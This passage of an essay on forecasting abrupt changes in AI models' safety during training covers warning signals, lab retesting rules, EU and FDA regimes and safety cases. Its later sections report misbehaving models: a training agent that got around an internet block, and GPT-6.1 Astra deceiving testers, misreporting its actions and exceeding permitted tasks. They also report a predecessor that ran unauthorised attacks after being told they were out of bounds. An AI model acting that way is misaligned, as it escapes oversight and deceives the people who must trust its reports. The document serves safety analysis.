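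The networks scored close to 1 on the systems they had been trained on. On the others, some did almost as well and some did no better than guessing. Networks trained on the vegetation model did much better on Ginzburg-Landau than networks trained on Ginzburg-Landau did on the vegetation model. Dylewsky and colleagues suspect that the warning signs are stronger in Ginzburg-Landau, so a network trained on it learns to respond only to signs that the other systems never show. If that is right, a warning system trained on small language models with very clear switches might miss fainter signs in a large one.

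### A law for induction heads

For at least one abrupt change in language models, researchers can calculate roughly when it will come. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models from scratch with different batch sizes (the number of passages the model sees per update) and context sizes (the length of each passage in tokens). They gave each model random sequences that repeated once, and measured how much attention its heads paid to the token that had come next the first time. They dated the appearance of induction heads to the point where this score began to climb. The number of updates needed was about

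U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the batch size and C the context size. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 passages it gives about 780 updates but 410 million tokens. A larger batch brings the heads sooner by the count of updates and later by the count of tokens, so a developer who schedules tests by one count could be badly out by the other.

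Model size made no significant difference, at least between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986, and the timing varied little across three random seeds.

This is a much better result than anything available for safety, though the correlation measures how well the formula fits rather than how accurately it forecasts in advance. Aoyama and colleagues refitted the formula for each of the other seeds they checked. They also mention a study by Zucchet and colleagues in which longer contexts delayed a similar ability on a task that required only recall. Such a rule may therefore hold for ordinary text but fail on a task that looks closely related.

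Whether the heads would form at all was partly predictable. Sixty models were trained on artificial text that varied in how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however often tokens recurred.

To find a similar law for safety, researchers would need many runs in which the same property switches, with checkpoints close enough together to time it. Few public models have such checkpoints even for induction heads. The OLMo models, for example, have checkpoints every 1,000 steps, and the first comes after 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late to catch the switch. Emergent misalignment also looks less regular than the formation of induction heads. In Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs of Qwen3-235B, its timing differed by about 12 steps out of 40.

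A safety law might also need more variables. *Evil Spectra* compared several Qwen3 models, datasets, batch sizes and optimisers (the procedures that turn errors into weight adjustments). The choice of optimiser mattered most. The rate of misalignment varied sevenfold between optimisers, while model size had a negligible effect. Schreiber and Goldstein had found a strong correlation with size across different model families. A law fitted to either set of results would probably give bad forecasts for the other.

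### Signals from inside a run

Without a law, a developer can watch the run itself for signs of slowing down, but ordinary safety scores are too noisy to show them. Suppose a model refuses about 99% of harmful requests, and its true refusal rate varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points and an autocorrelation of 0.9. Testing each checkpoint on 1,000 fresh requests adds a random error of about 0.3 points. The measured autocorrelation would then be only about 0.08, which would hide the warning. Raising it to about 0.8 would take 100,000 requests per checkpoint.

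Researchers have therefore looked for measures that change smoothly while behaviour stays the same. Nanda and colleagues built progress measures of this kind for grokking, using their network's five frequencies. But a network trained from a different random start may settle on different frequencies, so researchers can't simply apply the same measures to a new run from its first step.

Other measures of grokking don't require knowing the finished mechanism. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) tracks synergy, the information that a group of neurons carries jointly but none carries alone, and reports that early peaks in it can predict whether a network will grok. The outcome is often uncertain. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), only 168 runs grokked, about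 a third of the total. A second experiment in that paper, on very small networks that go through several transitions, gave widely different results depending on the rule used to identify transitions in the loss curve. If researchers can't agree on when a switch happened, they will also disagree about whether a warning came before it.

In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer (2026) propose a signal that should work for many kinds of transition, including changes in safety. During training, the developer regularly records the model's loss on each example in a fixed probe set, then computes a covariance matrix showing how the losses have varied together over a recent stretch of steps. Each eigenvalue of this matrix measures how much the losses vary along one shared pattern. The signal, which they call the spectral heat capacity, is the variance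 of these eigenvalues.

For example, if the losses of 100 probes each have a variance of 1 and fluctuate independently, every eigenvalue is 1 and the heat capacity is 0. If every pair then develops a correlation of 0.2, one eigenvalue rises to 20.8, the other 99 fall to 0.8, and the heat capacity rises to about 4. The average loss and the variance of each probe's loss stay the same. The participation ratio, a second measure that roughly counts how many independent patterns the losses follow, falls from 100 to about 20.

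The post *Early Warning Signals For Capabilities During Training* explains why a warning sign should appear before a new ability does. A new ability affects many examples at once, so training first has to find a direction in the weights that changes all of them, and then move far enough in that direction for the ability to work. Between these two steps, the losses on those examples start to fluctuate together, although the model's performance has hardly changed.

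Hennick and Corlouer prove that the signal gives early warning of second-order (continuous) transitions, and they test it on four known cases: simple linear networks, induction heads, grokking and emergent misalignment. The post reports that it worked in basically all of these settings without tuning. Because emergent misalignment is a safety property, this is some evidence that a developer could detect an abrupt change in a model's safety before it happens.

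The evidence is still thin. The work is a preprint, and the researchers tested the signal almost entirely on transitions they already knew about, which is the situation Boettiger and Hastings warned of. To use the signal, a developer would need to know how often it rises in runs where nothing switches. A commenter on the post asked whether it would also rise when a model learns a skill gradually, which seems quite possible. The signal also depends on which probes are used, as the post acknowledges. If none of them involves flattery, a growing tendency to flatter may not show up.

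The post also argues that first-order transitions generally give no early warning, since neither state has to weaken before the system jumps. This is true of a magnet that flips as soon as the field reverses, but not of one that stays in its old state until that state disappears, as in the 26 rounds. So the warning a developer gets may depend on the amount of noise in training as well as the type of transition.

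### Explaining, detecting and forecasting

Researchers may explain a switch in a run that is already over, detect one while it is happening, or forecast one in a run that hasn't reached it. People sometimes describe all three as predicting switches, but only a forecast gives a developer q before the training is done.

Explanations can look a lot like forecasts. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a theory in which training chooses between two solutions by comparing

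n × loss + λ × log n

for each, where n is the amount of data and λ measures the solution's complexity. The solution with the lower total wins. A simple but less accurate solution is ahead at first, and an accurate but complex one overtakes it later. If their losses differ by 0.001 and their complexities by 10, the change comes at about 117,000 examples.

In their example the simple solution is the misaligned one, so training might favour misalignment for a while and then switch to the solution the developer intended. If the more accurate solution is instead to exploit flaws in the reward, the same calculation describes a model that is safe at first and unsafe later. To predict when the switch will happen, a developer would need to know the loss and complexity of a solution that training hasn't found yet. The theory is also about Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat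 its application to ordinary training as a hypothesis.

| | Induction heads | Grokking | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation afterwards | Good for small models | Good for small networks | Partial |
| Detection during a run | Yes | Yes | Yes, with frequent tests or a suitable probe set |
| Forecast for a new run | Approximate timing | Some success at predicting whether it will happen | Not shown by the fine-tuning studies or by Hennick and Corlouer |

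For safety properties, the experiments have detected switches and partly explained them, but have not forecast them. Hennick and Corlouer come closest, but they applied their signal to a kind of run that they knew would switch. Arnold and Lörch found that the gradient peaks before behaviour changes, which might serve as a warning, although Rao and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually grows steadily as the training loss falls. This could also support forecasts, at least for changes that follow that pattern, but a developer would first have to measure the relationship on its own data.

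### Forecasting the next checkpoint

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post by Chan on the research blog of the AI governance organisation GovAI, proposes prediction evaluations, which test how well a developer can forecast its model's behaviour. The developer gives a regulator the model and its test results. The regulator prepares further tests on the same kinds of task, but with more varied inputs, and describes them in detail. Without running these tests, the developer predicts which ones the model will succeed at. If it is right only about half the time on yes/no questions, it has a poor understanding of how its results generalise. The regulator could then ask for more tests, or block release or further training until the predictions improve.

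Chan's proposal concerns one model in new situations, but it can be adapted to successive checkpoints. The developer would define a switch in each safety property as crossing a set failure rate. Before each round of training, it would state the probability that each property will have switched by the next checkpoint. It could base this forecast on the last checkpoint's results, the training plan and any warning signal. Someone else would hold the tests, run them after the round and score the forecast.

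The Brier score is a better measure of these forecasts than the share of right answers, because switches are probably rare. If two rounds in 50 bring a switch, a developer who always answers "no" is right 96% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a switch as 1 and no switch as 0, so lower is better. Suppose a developer gives 1% in 40 of the rounds and 20% in the other ten, and both switches come in those ten. That developer would score 0.032, compared with 0.038 for one who gave 4% every time.

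How a developer's score compares with others' matters more than the score itself. Chan suggests comparing forecasters with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. A developer that can't beat this group probably doesn't understand its model very well. Chan also worries that penalizing overconfidence about safety more heavily than overconfidence about danger would lead developers to exaggerate the danger. The Brier score avoids this because a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. The regulator can account for the harm a mistake would do when it decides how low q has to be.

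The record also gives an estimate of q. The rule of succession gives 3/52, or about 5.8%, for all 50 rounds together. Taken separately, the rounds that looked risky get 3/12, or 25%, and the rest get 1/42, or about 2.4%. If the developer puts q at 1% for the next round, a cautious outsider might use 2.4% until the record is longer. Neither figure is near 0.17%, but the forecasts have separated dangerous rounds from ordinary ones. The record would also show how often a signal like the heat capacity gives a false alarm.

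Such a record is hard to keep because a developer who expects a switch will usually change the training plan, and then nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. The developer could finish the original run on an isolated copy, but this costs money and may produce a dangerous model. Chan also points out that a developer who is unsure how its results generalise could run more tests instead of forecasting. This objection is strong when a switch is easy to detect, because testing the new checkpoint is then cheap and tells the developer more than a forecast could. Forecasts are more useful when a switch is hard to detect, or when the developer must decide whether to start the training.

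A good record provides little evidence about whether the first switch of a new kind is coming. We can forecast the magnet's next magnetisation by extending a straight line through the last two values. During the 26 passing rounds, these forecasts are never off by more than about 0.013. For round 27, the forecast is 0.74, but the actual magnetisation is −0.99. The rule of succession doesn't help either, because a round with a new reward signal or a new kind of data may not be exchangeable with the earlier ones.

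The record also covers only properties that someone thought to test. A record based on OpenAI's launch tests before April 2025 would have contained no forecasts about sycophancy, and its forecasts for the April update would probably still have scored well.

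## How long developers and regulators let a pass stand

Nobody can yet forecast when a safety property will change abruptly, so developers mostly follow a rule to decide when to retest. Every such rule depends on an assumption about how fast properties change. A company that retests every six months assumes that nothing important can go from safe to dangerous in less time than that, or that someone would notice if it did.

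### Counting compute

The first rules tied retesting to increases in computing power. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of voluntary commitments about dangerous models. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods, so a method that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the draft, says it required testing at least every twofold increase. In May 2024 Google DeepMind announced that it was aiming to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

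These companies train similar models in similar ways, so they were presumably estimating about the same speed, but their answers differ by a factor of three.

The rules suit pretraining better than fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment appear within about 40 training steps, which add almost nothing to a large model's total compute and take far less than three months. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a month after the previous version. Neither the compute threshold nor the time limit would have required a new test in these cases.

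Companies also test before a release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three early company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and described testing during training, before deployment and after deployment as typical. But the policies were mainly about dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so the tests could easily miss a change in how a model tends to behave.

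### The safety buffer

Testing that finds a dangerous ability only after a model has acquired it may come too late, because the model could be stolen or do harm during training. Developers therefore looked for warning abilities, which are weaker skills that should appear first. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion of later changes to the policy, quotes the first version on autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running. Testers were to use "simpler precursors" of the full task, and a model that succeeded at half of them would count as showing early signs of the ability.

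Anthropic set the safety buffer, the distance between the warning ability and the dangerous one, at a sixfold increase in effective compute. Suppose the warning ability appears at 10 units of compute and the dangerous ability at 60. If one test comes just before 10 and finds nothing, the next comes just before 40, which leaves time to stop. But the developer can then increase compute by only a factor of 1.5 before the dangerous ability appears. A month of testing on a checkpoint from day 60 of a training run would use up all of that margin if training continued at constant speed.

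All this assumes that a warning ability exists and appears far enough ahead of the dangerous one to act on. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that nobody can robustly justify this assumption, because no method predicts whether there will be a gap between the two abilities, or how large it will be. The two might appear together because both depend on some third factor. A model might also go from having few of the warning abilities to having all of them over a small increase in scale. Even a large gap does not help if a model can acquire the dangerous ability without the warning one, or if testers fail to elicit the warning ability.

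In some cases the assumption is fairly safe. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably be able to do basic programming before it can write complicated programs with hidden back doors. The warning can also come early when the dangerous task is a long chain of easier steps. In the earlier example of a 100-step break-in, the model could do most ten-step tasks long before it could complete many full attacks.

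It is much less clear what weaker skill would appear before a model became dishonest. A safety buffer for a tendency such as dishonesty would probably have to use early-warning signs from the training run, and no such sign has yet predicted an abrupt change in a model's safety.

Anthropic's experience supports Barnett and Thiergart's doubts. In the October 2024 notes of its online version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it did not explicitly design its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It lacked techniques to predict the buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, an assumption that an abrupt change would violate.

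According to the same notes, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It responded by extending the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. Better testing is a good reason to take longer, but it is unrelated to how fast models change.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review the list, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They also think nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so their rule might stop most work on the most advanced models. A regulator who found that too strict could still require the list. Anthropic would then have had to explain its evidence for the sixfold buffer when it adopted the figure, instead of a year later.

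### When the change is narrower than the interval

Suppose a company tests its model at 1, 4, 16 and 64 units of compute. A warning ability appears at 5 units and the dangerous one at 10. The test at 4 finds neither, and the test at 16 finds both, but by then the company has been training a dangerous model since 10. If it had tested at every doubling, it would have found the warning ability at 8. Tests at 1, 6 and 36 would also have found the warning ability in time, but only by luck, because if the abilities had appeared at 7 and 14, those tests would have missed both until 36.

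Suppose a warning sign appears at one level of training compute, the danger appears at g times that level, and the model is tested each time compute grows by a factor of r. If the timing of the change is independent of the testing schedule, the chance that no test falls between the warning and the danger is 1 − log g / log r when g is smaller than r, and zero otherwise.

| Gap | Test every 2x | Test every 4x | Test every 6x |
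|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 42% | 71% | 77% |
| 2x | 0% | 50% | 61% |
| 3x | 0% | 21% | 39% |
| 5x | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The table is optimistic because it assumes that a test in the gap always finds the warning ability. If the test finds it only 70% of the time, a company with a twofold gap and a fourfold interval has a 65% chance of missing the warning, rather than 50%.

At least one ability has developed this quickly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that in-context learning emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. It infers that a model's risks could change within a threefold increase or less, which would make OpenAI's shorter interval wiser than Anthropic's. Olsson and colleagues found that most of the improvement came while the number of training tokens doubled, which suggests an even narrower change. In-context learning isn't dangerous in itself and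 appears very early in training, so it provides little evidence about when a dangerous ability would emerge. But it does refute any general claim that abilities need a fourfold increase to develop.

### What replaced the intervals

Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every publicly deployed model and some that only its staff use. Between reports, the policy calls for a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model it judges to be "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed. It also calls for one, published within 30 days, when Anthropic finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any of those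 models.

Anthropic now relies on a judgement instead of a multiple of compute. If a model changes suddenly, this is better than a fixed interval, because Anthropic need not wait for the next scheduled date, but only if someone notices the change, which takes tests of some kind. A new public model that was no more capable than the last one but less honest would not meet the first condition. Anthropic does, though, publish a system card, a report on a model's tests, with new releases.

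When progress speeds up, models can also change more between evaluations scheduled a fixed number of months apart. A footnote to the policy gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold in a year, or 81-fold if the rate of progress doubles. Over six months, those rates would produce threefold and ninefold growth. A developer that expects AI to speed up the developer's research should therefore expect six-month-old reports to become less reliable, even if it keeps to the schedule.

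Anthropic (2026) explains in its post about the rewrite that passing and failing turned out to be less distinct than it had expected. Its models now do well on most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests alone don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study finishes, which means that even a clear result would have applied to an older model.

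Google DeepMind and OpenAI also moved away from counting compute. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Google DeepMind's rule that its governance bodies review a response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold". The company sets this threshold low enough to give warning that a model may become dangerous before the next tests, so it works as a safety buffer. OpenAI's April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework responds to events, including a new frontier model for release, a significant change in how people can use an existing model, and a minor update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. As with Anthropic's rule, OpenAI can't apply the last of these until it has measured the gain.

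In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet new laws in California and the EU, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new framework covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the Risk Reports for improving transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also thinks being honest about a company's constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow. That seems right, but an outsider could check whether Anthropic had tested after a fourfold increase more easily than whether a model is "significantly" more capable. SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning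 to investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explicitly lets a company rely on an earlier assessment under stated conditions. The Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. A company that signs the chapter on the most capable models normally has to bring in independent evaluators, and it has to update its report to the EU's AI Office on its most capable models at least every six months. The Code relaxes both duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

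The reference model must have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, or have been on the market before the Code came out. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think it unsafe. The new model must then meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm in question. The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk. Finally, the company must not know of any difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk.

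The benchmark condition is the most likely to catch an abrupt change because it requires results from the new model. It works well for sudden jumps in abilities that the benchmarks measure, but less well for rare failures, since Kaur's figures show that a few hundred prompts can easily miss a doubling of a low failure rate. Lightweight benchmarks also mostly measure what a model can do, so a model can become less honest without scoring higher on any of them.

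The condition about known differences covers tendencies and would stop a company that had added a reward signal it knew to be risky, but it doesn't cover a switch that nobody has noticed. If the EU had counted sycophancy as a major risk in April 2025 and OpenAI had applied these conditions to its GPT-4o update, the update could well have met all three, since its launch tests looked good and each change had seemed beneficial on its own.

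The Code also requires an updated report when a company has reason to think its case for safety no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's abilities. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. A pass therefore doesn't stand indefinitely in the EU, but the company decides, at least at first, whether a change is material.

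### How the US regulates changing medical devices

American regulators faced a similar problem with medical software that learns from new data. A company normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change to a medical device, which would make frequent retraining impractical. A 2022 law allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

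FDA guidance finalised in 2024 recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, assess their benefits and risks, and set out how the company will make and test each one, including the data, the retraining method and the performance the new version must reach. For example, the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner and state that the retrained version must still find at least 95% of strokes in a separate set of scans. If it finds only 93%, the company must not release it under the plan.

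With this approach the FDA can permit a change without predicting how the retrained program will behave. It approves a procedure, and every new version still has to pass its own tests. The company therefore doesn't have to assume that a small amount of training preserves safety. Even if a little retraining abruptly changed how the program detects strokes, patients would not be harmed as long as the tests caught the change before release.

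The plan works because the device has a narrow purpose. The FDA and the company can agree in advance on what good performance means, and the program cannot detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. A chatbot has millions of uses, and its developer can write release criteria only for the properties it thinks of. OpenAI could have followed such a plan perfectly in April 2025 and still released the sycophantic model. An AI regulator could still borrow the requirement to set the pass mark before training, since a developer that sets it afterwards may be tempted to choose one the new model meets.

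### Safety cases for changing models

In a safety case, a developer must write down its whole argument that a model is safe, including any reliance on earlier models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that companies use safety cases for decisions about development as well as deployment, and counts fine-tuning as development. Under this proposal, a developer could have to justify further training before doing it.

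*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the traditional method doesn't transfer easily to AI. An engineer who has validated an aircraft control system against fixed requirements can mostly rely on the safety case until the next design change. An organisation that builds a product on another company's language model may not know when the model has changed, because the supplier can update it without notice. For that organisation, q includes the chance that any further training has happened. The organisation could reduce this risk by using a fixed version, if the supplier offers one.

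In their classification of the reasoning used in safety cases, Lee and colleagues count the argument that an updated model matches its safe predecessors as inductive. It is a natural argument for a company with a long series of models, but its strength depends on what "matches" means. If it means matching test scores, the gap that Reynolds identified remains, because the scores may be a poorer guide to the new model than to the earlier ones. If it means the same kind of training, the developer should check whether that kind of training has ever caused a switch. Even 20 safe predecessors are weak evidence about q, by the rule of succession.

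Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely in the models it covers. It bases this conclusion on experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular training these models went through, and a direct assessment of their alignment.

The other grounds matter most if models can change abruptly. Examining the training can reveal a trigger such as reward hacking, and the assessment includes tests of the new models themselves. Together, the four grounds can provide more confidence than any one alone, but they add less if they share a weakness, such as a fault in Anthropic's alignment tests. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,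 a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed going further, by requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A developer could test its latest checkpoint, but the decision would be about weights that didn't exist yet. The developer would have to argue directly that the next stretch of training was unlikely to change anything important abruptly, or that it could contain the model if that happened. Few developers now have good evidence for the first claim. The second may be easier to support, because it depends on security and monitoring that people can inspect before training continues.

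An incident that month showed why containment during training matters. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the run stopped. The model therefore had time to act despite constant monitoring, and a test before release would have come far too late to prevent it.

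In a related decision in November, Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pre-training from that month to January so that it could first improve its alignment standards and the protection of its weights, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Delaying pre-training fits that view, since a model can't be tested before it exists.

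### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved the successor on 28 September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Mint adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when that was unsafe.

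Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult. An agent that has learned to keep going might also keep going when it should stop and ask. If OpenAI trained the model to be more persistent, that training may have caused the problem, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

The two models came so close together that a rule requiring reassessment after three or six months would not have applied. OpenAI found the problem because it ran fresh tests on the new model before release.

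It is harder to tell whether the model's behavior changed abruptly. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the new model did worse than the old one in two safety evaluations, which it does not name. The press accounts also give neither scores nor the amount of training that separates the two models. Jain's remark that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a modest decline rather than a collapse.

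GPT-6 Astra was also a doubtful reference model. Before its release, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the institute had tested on a smaller set. GPT-6 Astra sometimes continued after testers had told it that anything not on a list was out of bounds, and sometimes took an action after reasoning that it was out of bounds.

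The institute cautioned that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. GPT-6.1 failed different tests, so we can't tell from these figures how it would have done. Still, someone who had seen the rates rise over three models should have expected the fourth to have trouble staying within its authorisation. An argument that GPT-6.1 matched its safe predecessors would have been weak even if its scores had stayed the same, because the latest predecessor already had a serious problem of this kind.

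### Models that learn during use

Every rule so far assumes that a company finishes training a version, tests it and then releases it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a 2026 post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is about what happens if a model's weights keep changing while people use it. This is called continual learning, and it differs from the memory in current chatbots, which stores notes without changing the weights. A company can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a single harmful lesson from the weights.

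The post's example is a coding assistant called CodeBot, which updates itself whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. In the six months after it passes its safety tests and is released, it learns about ways to break into software from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It also learns that users who object to a refusal usually turn out to be legitimate, so it refuses less often. Neither change requires an attacker or a decision by the company to train a new version. The test report is still accurate about the original CodeBot, which nobody uses any more.

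The post compares an evaluation to something with a half-life. Suppose each update has a one in 10,000 chance of switching a safety property, and CodeBot updates once a day. A switch would become as likely as not after about 6,900 updates, or 19 years. But q would reach the 0.17% level from the earlier example after 17 days, or after 17 hours if the updates were hourly. A half-life could therefore make an old test look useful long after it stopped being a good basis for a decision.

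One proposed remedy is a drift bound, a limit on how far the model may move from its tested state before someone has to test it again. Choosing what to measure is difficult. Distance between weights is easy to calculate but can be a poor guide to behaviour, as Bakman and colleagues showed with the fragile models they built. A bound on behaviour would be more relevant, but the company would have to keep testing to know whether the model was within it. If the model also learned from those tests, it might learn to pass them without becoming safer.

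The post also suggests keeping logs of what the model learns and separating the parts of the network that hold its safety training from the parts that learn. Researchers might check after each batch of updates whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal are still there. This could catch damage before it affected behaviour, but current methods for studying a network's internals mostly assume fixed weights. The post acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed, and that continual learning had not yet reached frontier models at scale when the post was published in January 2026.

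In the meantime, a company could let a private copy of the model learn from users' corrections while users talk to a frozen version. Every week or month, the company would pause the copy's training, test it and, if it passed, release it to users. Users would have to wait for improvements, and an evaluation that took longer than the interval would delay the next version. But evaluators would again have a fixed checkpoint to test, and the company would know which checkpoint its users had.
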